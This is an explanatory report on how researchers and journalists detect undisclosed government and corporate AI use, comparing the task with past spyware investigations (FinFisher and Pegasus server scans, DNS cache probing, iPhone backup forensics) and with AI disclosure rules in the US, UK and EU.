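# How Civil Society Investigators Detect Undisclosed Uses of AI

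## What counts as a hidden AI deployment, and what an outsider can see

A deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) is undisclosed when a government or firm uses an AI system without telling the people affected, or the public. Civil society investigators, who work at universities, charities and newsrooms, try to find such deployments from the outside. They have no power to search an office or compel a witness, so they rely on what they can lawfully examine, such as a phone whose owner consents, a published document, a purchase record or a server that responds to anyone who connects.

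Their model is the study of commercial spyware, software that firms sell to governments for secretly reading the contents of a person's phone. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, and the Security Lab, Amnesty International's technical team, shaped that study. Vendors and customers kept quiet about who had bought what and whose phones they had entered, but the two labs identified products, traced them to probable government customers and found infected phones belonging to journalists and activists. With hidden AI, the party that holds the facts also has little reason to share them, which raises the question of how much of the spyware method carries over.

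The definition covers cases that have little in common technically. A government agency's staff might draft public notices with a chatbot and issue them under the agency's name without disclosing that they used AI. A firm might advertise its writing assistant as AI but not name the company whose model produces the text, so customers do not know which model they are paying for or which company receives their drafts. A police force might buy video-search software under a public contract, and the product's brochure might list a face-recognition module, but nobody outside the force knows whether officers have switched the module on or whom they look for with it.

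### Presence, identity, operator and use

An investigation may establish four things about a deployment: whether someone used AI at all (presence), which system it was (identity), who ran it (operator), and what they ran it for (use). Evidence for one of these can be worthless for another. A contract for the police software is strong evidence of identity and operator, but it does not establish use. A notice full of phrases typical of chatbots is evidence of presence, but the agency's name at the top does not establish the operator. A contractor may have written the text, or an employee may have pasted a draft into a personal chatbot account without the agency having deployed anything.

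Spyware researchers face these gaps too. They can identify the product from code on a phone, but they have to infer which government was behind the attack. They can at least assume the spyware was used for surveillance, because that is its only use. A language model has thousands of uses, most of them mundane, so an investigator who has proved that one is present may still not know whether it is being used for anything important.

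### Where the traces are

Spyware must get onto its victim's phone, through a link or a flaw in an app, run there, and send what it collects to a server that the operator or the vendor controls. Any of these steps can leave a forensic artefact, which is a trace such as a log entry, a file or the name of a running process. The victim owns the phone, so they can hand it over for examination. Investigators can then use an internet address found on the phone to find the server, and use the server's peculiarities to find others like it.

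Most AI systems run on the operator's own servers or those of a provider such as OpenAI or Google, not on the device of the person they affect. Someone who walks past a camera linked to face recognition has nothing to examine afterward, and someone who receives a letter drafted by a chatbot has only the letter. Someone who uses a writing assistant has an app to examine, but the app may send text to the firm's server, which passes it on to the model's provider. The user's phone then never contacts the provider. Some apps contain a model, and an investigator can unpack those apps and look inside.

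Shared servers are another obstacle. A large AI provider answers requests from millions of customers through the same addresses, so a connection to one of them reveals little about who is making the request or why. Finding a server that exists to control spyware, by contrast, is itself evidence of a spyware operation, because such a server has no legitimate users.

The place from which an investigator observes a system, its vantage point, therefore limits what the investigator can learn.

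| Vantage point | What an outsider can examine | What it may establish | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own device | App files, logs, connections | Presence, sometimes identity | What happens on the operator's servers |
| A network link | Size, timing and direction of data packets | Presence of an AI service | Content and purpose |
| The service itself | Answers to chosen questions | Identity of the model | Other customers and their uses |
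| Published output | Wording, leftover phrases, hidden marks | Presence | Who wrote it, and how much of the work AI did |
| Official and commercial records | Contracts, manuals, registers, replies to records requests | Identity and operator | Whether anyone used the system |
| The open internet | Servers that reply to a scan | Identity, sometimes operator | The data inside and its purpose |

Published output is the obvious place to start with the agency's notices, and often the only one. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, favour it because journalists, academics or charities can test public text themselves, whereas access to procurement records, vendor agreements and usage logs often depends on insiders or on the government's own reporting. They cite a precedent from 1954, when the economist Armen Alchian inferred from share prices that lithium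 was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. The comparison slightly overstates what published text can reveal. Alchian identified a material, but a sign of AI in a ministry's prose may, as Atkinson and O'Bryan concede, reveal more about how a bureaucracy produces documents than about what its senior policymakers do. Current methods also can't reliably distinguish AI drafting from editing or summarising.

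An investigator would test the writing assistant by asking it questions. For the police software, the investigator would start with records and then look for exposed servers.

### What counts as disclosure

Before calling a deployment undisclosed, an investigator has to check what the operator has already published and what the law required it to publish. A hidden deployment can be lawful. Official registers have large gaps, many of them deliberate.

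**United States.** *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, required federal agencies to submit an inventory of their AI uses by 22 December 2025 and publish it by 28 January 2026. The inventory covers pilots and systems still in development, AI embedded in other software, and tools an agency bought as well as those it built. The form has a field for the vendor's name. But the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not file, other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system, and most research use is exempt. Agencies may also withhold a use from the public version if a freedom of information exemption would cover it, though not merely to avoid embarrassment or to conceal a violation of law.

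The chatbot-drafted notices fall into a different gap. The budget office listed 20 common uses that an agency may report collectively, including "generating first drafts of documents." Unless the use counts as high-impact, one line can cover every office in the agency. An agency could therefore draft hundreds of notices with a chatbot and comply fully without telling the reader of any particular notice.

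The inventory is nonetheless large. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. The agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact. FedScoop, a trade publication, reports growth of nearly 70% over the same period, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, so the two outlets evidently started from different counts. Roughly 9% of the 2025 entries were retired systems, according to FedScoop, and others were not yet in operation, so the total is not a count of AI systems in use.

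The federal AI inventory covers federal law enforcement, but city and state police do not report to it. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, law enforcement accounts for 170 entries at the Department of Justice, 54% of its inventory, and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a December 2023 review by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, as evidence that the inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. The review examined the inventories of 23 civilian agencies. A missing entry therefore does not prove that an agency has no such system, or that it meant to hide one.

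**United Kingdom.** The British register is narrower and more detailed. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government bodies to publish a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The register held 125 records as of April 2026, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

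The policy excludes civil servants' ad hoc use of chatbots, giving the example of Microsoft Copilot summarising a meeting. Local police forces are not among the bodies required to publish records, so they can choose whether to publish. Public bodies sometimes respond to a records request by refusing to confirm or deny that relevant records exist. If a central government department would respond that way about a tool, the policy tells it not to publish a record. The UK government expects such cases to be rare, but an outsider who finds no record still cannot tell whether there is no tool, the tool is out of scope, the record is overdue, or the tool is being kept secret.

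**European Union.** The EU's AI Act contains duties to inform people and duties to register systems, and since 2026 the two have had different timetables. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in policing, schools and hiring. It left most of the transparency duties in Article 50 unchanged. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms that the only one of these transparency duties to be postponed was the duty to mark AI output, and only for systems already on the market.

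| Duty under the AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling deepfakes and certain AI-written text | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI output so that software can recognise it | In force since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Rules for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as policing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
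| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance due by 2 August 2030, sooner if the design changes significantly |
| Registering high-risk systems in an EU database | Start date unclear; database not yet open |

The labelling duty covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This appears to include the agency's notices, since the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* (2026) lists public administration among the subjects that the European Commission counts. But Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that no label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes responsibility for it. In the Commission's reading, the review must be substantive, and the exception no longer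 applies if AI materially changes the text after sign-off. Proving that a chatbot wrote a notice therefore doesn't prove a breach. An investigator would also need to know what the official did before signing, which can rarely be learned from the text.

These readings are based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission issued the guidelines as a draft in July and planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready. The date the duties took effect did not depend on the guidelines.

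In *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, the Euractiv journalist Henning (2026) reported that the Commission would open its database of high-risk AI systems only in the second half of 2027. Henning also noted that the amending law had not moved Article 49, which contains the duty to register, so firms might still have had to register by 2 August 2026. There is a good argument that they did not have to, because Article 49 applies to high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the provisions that decide which systems are high-risk to December 2027 and August 2028. Either way, in December 2026 the public has no EU register to search.

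The database will be of limited help to outsiders when it opens. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, police, migration and border systems go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Statewatch's *Annex II*, the civil liberties group's marked-up copy of the registration form, shows that operators give fewer details even there. Outsiders would therefore not see the police force with the face-recognition module, even if it registered correctly. Private firms that only use a high-risk system need not register that use, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database. The writing assistant would not normally be registered either, because helping people write is not a high-risk use. Article 50 requires its maker to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, but not to tell them whose model it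 is.

### How often a test is wrong

When the registers don't list a deployment, investigators turn to tests, which can be wrong. For a test of AI-written text, the false positive rate is the share of human-written documents that the test attributes to a machine, and the base rate is the share of all tested documents that are machine-written. A reader needs both to know how far to trust a flag. If people wrote almost every document in an archive, even a test that seldom errs can flag more human-written documents than machine-written ones, because there are so many more of them to misclassify. If a chatbot wrote half the documents, most of the same test's flags will be right.

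Spyware investigators have an easier task than people looking for undisclosed AI. They can search a phone for an indicator of compromise, a specific artefact, such as a domain name already linked to an attack, that an uninfected phone is unlikely to contain. They also tend to examine the phones of people who had reason to be suspicious, which are more likely to be infected. Many tests for AI instead measure how closely material resembles AI output, and a person's own writing can resemble a chatbot's.

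The official registers give a rough base rate of AI use for the bodies that report. An agency that has declared chatbot drafting is more likely to produce machine-written text than one that has posted a notice saying it uses no AI. The American military and intelligence services file nothing, so an investigator has to estimate their base rate from other evidence.

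## Finding spyware by scanning the internet, 2012 to 2018

A server that collects data from infected phones and computers must be reachable over the internet, and usually anyone can reach it. Between 2012 and 2018, Citizen Lab and its collaborators used this weakness to map the customers of three spyware vendors, FinFisher, Hacking Team and NSO Group, starting each time from a few malicious files or links.

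The work begins with one confirmed case, typically a suspicious attachment or link that a target has passed on. Researchers run it on a machine they control and note which server it contacts. They then send that server requests, some deliberately malformed, and look for oddities in the replies. Oddities that ordinary servers don't share can become a server fingerprint, a set of features that distinguishes one product's servers from all others. A vendor sells much the same server software to every customer, so a fingerprint taken from one customer's server often matches the rest. Next, the researchers scan the internet for matches. The IPv4 address system has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program to try them all. Finally, they group the matches that seem to belong to the same operator.

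### The FinFisher scans

The Munich firm Gamma International made FinFisher, a spyware suite it sold only to governments. In 2012 Bahraini activists received emails with infected attachments. Citizen Lab identified the spyware in them as FinSpy, FinFisher's main program. It contacted a server in Bahrain. Rapid7's *Analysis of the FinFisher Lawful Interception Malware* (2012) reports that Claudio Guarnieri, a researcher at that security firm, sent the server a crude web request. The server replied with the text "Hallo Steffi" on ports the spyware used to exchange binary data.

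Rapid7 was already surveying the internet and storing the replies, so Guarnieri could search those without running a new scan. He found 11 more addresses in ten other countries. When he tested those addresses live, only one, in Latvia, still gave the odd reply. Gamma denied that the servers were its product, and Guarnieri conceded that he could not guarantee a link between the phrase and the spyware, or tell whether any government ran the servers. He did find some support for the link, because the addresses that had returned the phrase also had port 4111 open, and the Bahraini sample was programmed to try that port.

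Within weeks, *The SmartPhone Who Loved Me* (Marquis-Boire, Marczak and Guarnieri, 2012) reported better evidence from a scan for servers that could complete the opening exchange of FinSpy's own communication protocol. A server that can do this is almost certainly running FinSpy, whereas a stray phrase might be a coincidence. All five of the servers Rapid7 had found that were still reachable completed the exchange, and the scan found eight new ones, including one at Turkmenistan's Ministry of Communications. The American server took about 125 milliseconds to respond on one port but between 740 and 1,510 on the port that served FinSpy, which suggested that it was passing the spyware traffic to another computer elsewhere.

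Around October 2012 the servers changed again and stopped matching, although the researchers had never published the handshake test. The researchers then built another fingerprint. According to Citizen Lab's *You Only Click Twice* (2013), the next scan took about two months and more than 12 billion packets, and found 36 servers, 30 of them new, in 19 countries. One, in Germany, had an address registered to Gamma International. Researchers also obtained a new FinSpy sample that used photographs of an Ethiopian opposition group as bait. It connected to a server in Ethiopia that Rapid7 had found by scanning months earlier. This evidence made Gamma's denial hard to sustain. A month later, Citizen Lab's *For Their Eyes Only* (2013) added 11 more, bringing the number of countries to 36.

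Finding a server in a country did not show that its government had bought the spyware. Citizen Lab warned that many of the servers were at commercial hosting companies, where a customer from any country could have rented them.

### From the relay to the customer

FinFisher was designed so that a government customer kept its master server on its own premises and could rent relays from hosting companies abroad to pass traffic between that server and infected devices. According to the product's documentation, a researcher would find it "practically impossible" to locate the headquarters.

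Citizen Lab's *Pay No Attention to the Server Behind the Proxy* (2015) explains how decoy pages exposed the master servers behind the relays. Someone who opened a FinFisher server's address in a web browser usually saw a decoy page, often the Google or Yahoo home page. The relay forwarded the request to the master, which fetched the page. So the researchers sent the query "What is my IP address?" to servers that used Google as their decoy. The relay passed the query to the master, the master passed it to Google, and Google's reply, which contained the master's address, came back the same way. A query to one server in the United States returned an address in Indonesia, where Guarnieri had found a FinFisher server three years earlier.

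Yahoo's page was customised for the visitor's location, though it did not give an address. A server in Lithuania returned the page with the weather for Caracas, so its master was probably in Venezuela.

The 2015 scans found 135 servers, counting both relays and masters, and Citizen Lab inferred 33 likely government users in 32 countries. The inference assumes that a master in a country belongs to that country's government. In a footnote to the report, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2015) accept that an agency could run its master from abroad, but they think it unlikely because the agency would have to trust a foreign network with its surveillance.

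The researchers also named ten specific agencies, though the strength of the evidence varied. The Lebanese server was in a range of IP addresses registered to "General_Security", and the Bangladeshi one shared a block of only four addresses with the mail server of the country's military intelligence agency. The Egyptian link came from the leaked emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware firm and rival of FinFisher's maker. A Hacking Team employee had sent an email from the same IP address as the FinFisher server on a day when he was due to deliver a product to Egypt's Technology Research Department. The Serbian server was in the same block of 64 addresses as the security agency's website, and its address was close to that of a computer whose name resembled the email address of someone who had written to Hacking Team about a demonstration in Belgrade.

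The same leak, some 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files that hackers published in July 2015, made it possible to check how good this sort of inference is. *Mapping Hacking Team's "Untraceable" Spyware* (Marczak, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2014) had named 21 governments as suspected customers, mostly by following chains of relays to their end. The company had never confirmed its client list (The Intercept, 2015). All 21 countries appear in the lists of clients that SiliconANGLE and OCCRP's *Online Surveillance Firm 'Hacking Team' Gets Hacked* drew from the leak. The digital rights group EFF counted at least 38 government users in the files, so the scans had missed many, though some of these may have bought the product after the scans ended. The leak also bears on the assumption about location, since Security Affairs' *Deep dive into attribution trove of Hacking Team* found that at least a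 few customers kept their collecting server in their own country.

For Hacking Team, then, the scans were reliable when they identified a country as a customer, but a country's absence from the results was little evidence that it wasn't one. This is about as good a test as the field has, but it covers one vendor at one time and only checks the identification of countries, not of agencies or victims.

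### "Hide and Seek"

On 10 August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received a text message with a link. He forwarded it to the researcher Bill Marczak instead of clicking, according to *Chasing Shadows* (Deibert, 2025), an account of Citizen Lab by its director. The lab opened the link on a test phone and captured a copy of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli firm NSO Group, along with three previously unknown ways of breaking into an iPhone.

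Pegasus servers also had decoy pages at two specific paths, and a scan for these pages found 237 servers. Nearly all went offline before the lab published its findings on 24 August. NSO then removed the decoys. Its new servers closed the connection without sending anything unless the visitor requested a valid page, such as a working attack link.

A server that returns no page is harder to recognise, but it still has to set up an encrypted connection before a visitor can request one. In *Hide and Seek*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2018) built one fingerprint from that step and two more from how NSO's servers were configured to forward traffic. They counted a server as NSO's if it matched the encryption fingerprint and at least one of the others. One operator had carelessly reused some of its old machines, which helped the lab keep track of the new system. Between August 2016 and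 August 2018, the scans found 1,091 matching IP addresses and 1,014 domain names pointing to them.

Citizen Lab used a technique it named Athena to sort most of these matches into 36 groups. Each group seemed to be a separate Pegasus system with its own operator, although the lab acknowledged that some might be NSO's demonstration or test systems. The lab did not publish the fingerprints or explain how Athena works, because anyone who had that information could list NSO's domains, including those in use for legitimate investigations. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the 36 groups correspond to 36 operators.

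The researchers also read the domain names in the servers' TLS certificates, the files a server uses to set up encrypted connections. Operators often chose names that would look familiar to their targets. One group used politica504 and eltiempo-news, which pointed to Honduras, whose dialling code is 504. Another used French names, including one that means "new president". Such names are a clue to whom the operator hoped to deceive, but they don't show that anyone was deceived. The lab found no suspected infections for the group with the Honduran names.

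The scans also let the lab check a claim NSO had reportedly made to business associates, that the 2016 exposure disrupted its work for about 30 minutes. The lab saw about seven operators online a month after the exposure, and 14 after two months.

### Reading other people's lookups

To find out where the 36 systems were being used, the lab turned to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into the numerical IP addresses computers use to reach each other. When a phone connects to a named site, it first looks up the address on a DNS server, by default one run by its internet provider. If that server doesn't have the address, it queries other servers, then keeps a copy of the answer in a temporary store, or cache, so that it can respond faster to the next customer. The domain's owner sets how long the copy lasts, for instance 300 seconds.

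DNS cache probing lets a researcher find out whether someone using a provider's DNS server has recently looked up a spyware domain. The server keeps a copy of the answer for a limited time, and its reply to the researcher includes the time left. If the limit is 300 seconds and the copy has 180 seconds left, someone looked up the domain 120 seconds ago. The researcher does not learn who it was, but an infected phone contacts its operator's servers regularly, so its provider's cache should repeatedly contain their names.

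An ordinary query would make the DNS server fetch and store the answer, and the researcher would then detect their own lookup. Citizen Lab therefore sent nonrecursive queries, which instruct the server to check only its cache. Many providers can also block queries from outside their networks, so the lab sent its queries through open forwarders. These are often misconfigured routers or other household devices that accept queries from anyone and pass them on to the provider's server as if the queries were their own. Each round of probing used about 38,000 forwarders, none of them in mainland China.

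**False positives.** Some forwarders occasionally ignore the nonrecursive instruction, so a probe can put a name into a cache where a later probe finds it. Other researchers may also notice the probing and look up the same names. To measure the first kind of error, the lab added random strings to 50 domains, creating names that nobody could have looked up, and probed for them for 24 hours, so any hit had to be false. It then devised filters that removed every false hit. The filters discarded repeated sightings of the same lookup, hits with implausible times left in the cache, and all hits from the country that hosted the server. The lab also required at least four surviving responses for a domain in any one network.

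The false positive rate of zero is limited evidence of the filters' accuracy, because the lab designed them to produce that rate on the same experiments. The experiments also could not measure false positives caused by curious researchers, who might look up real spyware domains but would have no reason to look up random strings.

Another rule was meant to exclude people who looked up a spyware domain without being infected, for example by tapping a link that failed. When Citizen Lab and Amnesty International published findings on 1 August 2018, NSO's systems shut down in stages, and for most operators two domains stayed online longest. The lab took these to be the control servers, kept running so that infected phones could receive new instructions. It counted a suspected infection only if a network's cache had contained both domains. The lab accepted that its strict filters could also discard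 real infections.

**Ethics.** The owners of the forwarders had not agreed to take part. Citizen Lab argued that the burden on them was negligible, at under one request per second and less than 100 megabytes a day in total, and that so little traffic was unlikely to prompt a warning from their providers. The technique also reveals something about what strangers look up. The person who first presented it, in 2004, considered it a threat to privacy and wanted providers to block it. Citizen Lab asked only about domains it had tied to NSO, and the results described the behaviour of a whole network. But in a small network that could come close to watching one person, as a case in Quebec later showed.

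### What the map of 45 countries meant

The probing revealed suspected infections in 45 countries, and at least ten operators appeared to be monitoring phones in more than one country. One operator, which the lab called KINGDOM and linked to Saudi Arabia, had suspected infections in 12 countries, including Canada, France and Britain.

Citizen Lab reports suspected infections for 33 operators, but its tables show them for only 27. Three of the 36 operators had shut down in mid-2017, a year before the probing began, so 33 may be the number the lab could probe.

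The evidence behind the map gets weaker at each step. Citizen Lab observed that the matching servers existed and that devices on particular networks had looked up their names, though only the lab can check the fingerprints used to match the servers. It could strongly infer that the devices were infected, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to look up both of an operator's control domains repeatedly. The devices' locations are less certain, because a phone that uses a satellite connection or a virtual private network, which routes its traffic through another place, can appear to be in another country. Citizen Lab called the country results a guide for further investigation. To judge which government was responsible, the lab relied on the pattern of countries, the wording of the domains and what it knew of earlier attacks.

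NSO called the list of countries "simply inaccurate" and said it did not operate in many of them. Citizen Lab replied that the list showed where infected phones seemed to be, and that a customer in one country could spy on a phone in another. The reply is sound, but it means the list cannot be used to count NSO's customers by country.

NSO added that it had designed Pegasus not to work in the United States. The lab answered that it had infected its own test phone there in 2016 with the link sent to Mansoor, and that a suspected Mexican operator had tried to infect the phone of a child in the country. The test disproves the claim for the 2016 version, but the only evidence for 2018 was the cache hits, and NSO could have changed the product in between.

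NSO also said that it sold only to governments, to fight crime and terrorism, and that an ethics committee with outside experts reviewed every sale. Scans can't show what a contract permits, so the lab pointed to the journalists and lawyers whom Pegasus customers had already targeted. It also observed that NSO had published nothing about the committee's members or decisions. Hacking Team had once advertised an outside panel that turned out to be a law firm.

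### One phone in Quebec

Citizen Lab's *The Kingdom Came to Canada* (2018) shows how much extra work it takes to identify a person from a cache. On some summer evenings, a suspected KINGDOM infection in Quebec moved from a home internet provider's network to one used by the province's universities, and later moved back. The researchers guessed that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia would be spying on a Saudi, so they asked around among Saudis in Quebec for someone with those habits. They found one match, Omar Abdulaziz, a student and well-known critic of the Saudi government. He had a regular evening activity on campus, and on two days his movements matched the times when the infection changed networks.

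Two evenings were not much evidence, but the researchers then looked through Abdulaziz's text messages and found a fake parcel notice with a link to a domain they had already tied to Pegasus. The notice had arrived on a day when he had ordered something from Amazon. It does not prove that his was the phone in the data, because a prominent dissident might have received such a link anyway. But it makes a coincidence much harder to believe, since any other victim would have had to interest the Saudi operator, use the same home network and connect to the university network on the same two evenings. Citizen Lab considered that possibility, knew of nobody who fit that description, and concluded with "high confidence" that Pegasus had infected Abdulaziz's phone. It could not prove that he had tapped the link, and it had no forensic data from the phone.

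## Finding spyware on phones, 2018 to 2022

Until about 2019, the evidence that investigators found on phones was typically a message like Omar Abdulaziz's fake parcel notice. Pegasus customers mostly sent links in text messages, and researchers relied on finding these messages and matching them to Pegasus servers, as Amnesty International analyst Maynier explains in *Smartphone et forensique*.

The method fails against zero-click attacks, which infect a phone without any action by its owner, for example through a flaw in how a messaging app handles incoming files. The target doesn't need to open a link, so there may be nothing to pass on to a researcher. *Exploit Archaeology* (O'Cearbhaill and Marczak, 2022), a joint study by Amnesty and Citizen Lab, traced NSO's zero-click attacks on iPhones back to July 2017.

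In Morocco, Amnesty found another attack that needed no message. In July 2019 the activist Maati Monjib tried to open Yahoo's French site, and three milliseconds later his iPhone recorded a redirect to a strange address at free247downloads.com. Amnesty concluded that someone had tampered with the connection, using either a fake phone mast or equipment at the mobile operator.

Investigators therefore had to look for traces in the phone's own records. The most thorough way to read an iPhone's records is to jailbreak it, which means removing Apple's restrictions on access to its files. But jailbreaking can damage a phone or leave it less secure, and many banking apps stop working afterwards. Amnesty instead relied mainly on backups, which are copies of an iPhone's data that its owner can save to a computer. There was little guidance on how to find traces of spyware in backups, because most phone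 forensics is done for police who want to know what the owner did. The analysts went through the system files one by one, and most of these files were undocumented.

The most useful record was a database of how much mobile data each process, or running program, had used. Its entries go back to the phone's last reset. They also carry over when the owner moves to a new phone and restores a backup, so analysts sometimes found traces of an infection from a phone the owner no longer had. Analysts did not find the spyware itself. Recent versions of Pegasus seemed to vanish when the phone restarted, and in 2022 the newest iPhone copy that researchers had identified and analysed was from 2016.

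### From a known server to a list of names

Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) explains how the analysts identified Pegasus without a copy of it. They started with phones that had contacted a known Pegasus server and looked at what else the phone had recorded at that moment. The iPhone of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist, had these entries for 11 February 2019:

| Time | What the phone recorded |
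|---|---|
| 14:45:45 | The browser stored a file from a Pegasus server |
| 14:45:53 | The browser stored the site's icon |
| 14:45:54 | A settings file appeared, probably to stop crash reports from reaching Apple |
| 14:45:56 | A process named "bh" ran |
| 14:46:23 | A process named "roleaboutd" ran |

An appendix to the same report lists the icon and the two processes an hour earlier, though it also labels its times UTC. One version is probably in Moroccan time. The mistake is unfortunate because the method depends on the order of events, but a second attack shows the same pattern. On 13 September 2019, "bh" ran 15 seconds after the phone stored an icon from the Pegasus site, and both versions show that interval.

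The name "bh" also appeared on Monjib's phone. It occurs in the code of the Pegasus copy that Citizen Lab captured in 2016 from the attack on Ahmed Mansoor, in a component that prepares the phone for the rest of the spyware. This ties the name to NSO's product independently of any list of servers. Amnesty also checked that Apple had not shipped programs named "pcsd" or "fmld", two other names from Monjib's phone, in recent versions of its system. Many of the names look like misspellings of Apple's own, such as "launchafd" for "launchd".

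The analysts then searched other phones for the same names. When they found one, they checked what had happened in the preceding minutes for signs of how the attacker had got in. iPhones kept a log of the accounts that apps such as iMessage had looked up. The logs on the phones of two Hungarian journalists, András Szabó and Szabolcs Panyi, contained the same two unfamiliar email addresses. On Szabó's phone, known Pegasus processes ran within six minutes of the second lookup. The same address tended to recur among targets of what appeared to be the same government, so it could also suggest which phones shared an attacker. However, Amnesty International warns that a lookup alone does not show that anyone attempted an attack.

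Finally, the analysts combined the records from each phone into a timeline. An odd process name might be a coincidence, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for a visit to a Pegasus server, a change to the crash settings and two suspect processes, all within a minute. A timeline can also show how much data left the phone, though not what the data contained. On 13 June 2019, for instance, a process on Szabó's phone sent about 27 megabytes.

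That process had no name because later versions of Pegasus deleted the names of their processes from the database. They often left the matching record of data use behind, and the analysts began to treat these orphaned records as a sign of infection. As of 2021, neither Amnesty nor Citizen Lab had seen one on a phone without other signs of Pegasus. Maynier later reported very rare exceptions, probably caused by a fault in restoring backups, and concluded that an orphaned record is an important clue but not proof.

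### The Mobile Verification Toolkit

Amnesty published its software, the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT), along with the method. The owner makes an encrypted backup, which holds more data than an unencrypted one, and MVT decrypts it. Separate modules then extract records such as text messages, browsing history and processes, arrange the events by date, and compare them with a file of indicators of compromise. In Maynier's sample run, MVT loads 1,499 indicators for Pegasus and 330 for spyware from another vendor, Cytrox, and produces one warning, for a process named "actmanaged". An analyst would then examine what else the phone recorded around that time.

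Amnesty also released the indicators, including 700 domains, and the traces it had found on each phone. A second laboratory with the same backup can therefore repeat the test and, if it disagrees, identify the disputed record or indicator. Other laboratories could not repeat Citizen Lab's 2018 scans this way because Citizen Lab kept its server fingerprints secret. To check whether an indicator belongs to Pegasus, a reader has to go back to the timelines and judge whether the link to NSO is convincing, because repeating the comparison does not test that link.

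NSO could also read the published indicators. O’Cearbhaill and Marczak suspect that, after the publication, NSO changed one of its attacks so that it no longer left a telltale file. According to MVT's documentation, public indicators can miss recent traces, and a reliable examination also needs unpublished ones. Outsiders can therefore repeat the test more reliably for older infections than for recent ones.

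Amnesty also worried that police could misuse MVT on an activist's confiscated phone. The tool's licence permits use only with the phone owner's consent.

### What the Pegasus Project found

Amnesty developed much of this method for the Pegasus Project, a 2021 investigation by 17 news organisations. Amnesty and Forbidden Stories, a journalism charity in Paris, had obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which the journalists believed NSO's customers had selected as potential targets. Reporters identified the owners of some of the numbers and asked to examine their phones.

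Amnesty examined 67 phones. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists that took part in the investigation, gives the overall results. *Despite the hype, iPhone security no match for Israel's NSO Group spyware* (2021), a Washington Post story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, gives separate results for iPhones and Android phones.

| | Examined | Infected | Attempt only | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
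| iPhones | 52 | 23 | 11 | 18 |
| Android phones | 15 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| All | 67 | 23 | 14 | 30 |

Amnesty found traces on 37 phones, or 55%. According to Maynier, the share was over 75% among iPhones that the owner was already using at the time of the suspected attack. Neither figure measures how common Pegasus is among journalists in general, because all these phones were on the list. iMessage played a part in 13 of the 23 infections, so a search for suspicious text messages would have missed many of them.

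The investigators could also check the forensic results against the list, which recorded when someone had selected each number. On 27 of the phones, Amnesty found 84 traces that closely matched these times. Of these, 59 appeared within 20 minutes of the selection and 15 within one minute. The figures exclude traces that matched no entry, so they are not a success rate. Still, if Amnesty had been mistaking ordinary iPhone activity for Pegasus, there would be no reason for so many of its "traces" to appear just after the owner's number was selected.

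NSO denied that the list showed targets. Its lawyers thought the numbers looked like the results of HLR lookups, which query a phone network's database to find out whether a phone is switched on and where it is connected. OCCRP observes that this is compatible with the journalists' reading, since an attacker needs to know whether a phone is reachable. A source familiar with Pegasus told the reporters that the spyware had such lookups built in. Nobody established who had compiled the list. According to OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds* (2021), NSO's chief executive continued to dispute the findings but disclosed that the company had ended contracts with two customers.

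NSO also said it had found no evidence of Pegasus targeting Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist whom Saudi agents killed in October 2018. Amnesty had found traces of an infection on her phone from the days after the killing. NSO did not publish records that would let anyone test its denial. It has also maintained that it cannot see whom its customers target. If that is true, it is hard to see how the company could rule out an attack on a particular person.

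Android keeps far fewer of the logs that the method needs, so the Android results do not show that Android phones were safer. Investigators found the three Android attempts through older kinds of evidence, such as text messages with Pegasus links. A Google spokesperson told the Washington Post that permanent logs would help investigators but also attackers.

Evidence of a zero-click attack occasionally survives on an Android phone. O’Cearbhaill and Marczak describe the phone of a dissident's relative, on which WhatsApp crashed twice in four minutes in July 2018. Both crashes involved calls from the same Cypriot number, and the leaked list showed that someone had selected the relative's number 59 seconds before the first crash. The case fits a WhatsApp flaw that NSO's customers are known to have used, but the researchers could recognise it only because the crash files had survived and they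 had the list. Citizen Lab has since found a trace of spyware from another vendor, Paragon, on Android phones.

### How blind was the peer review?

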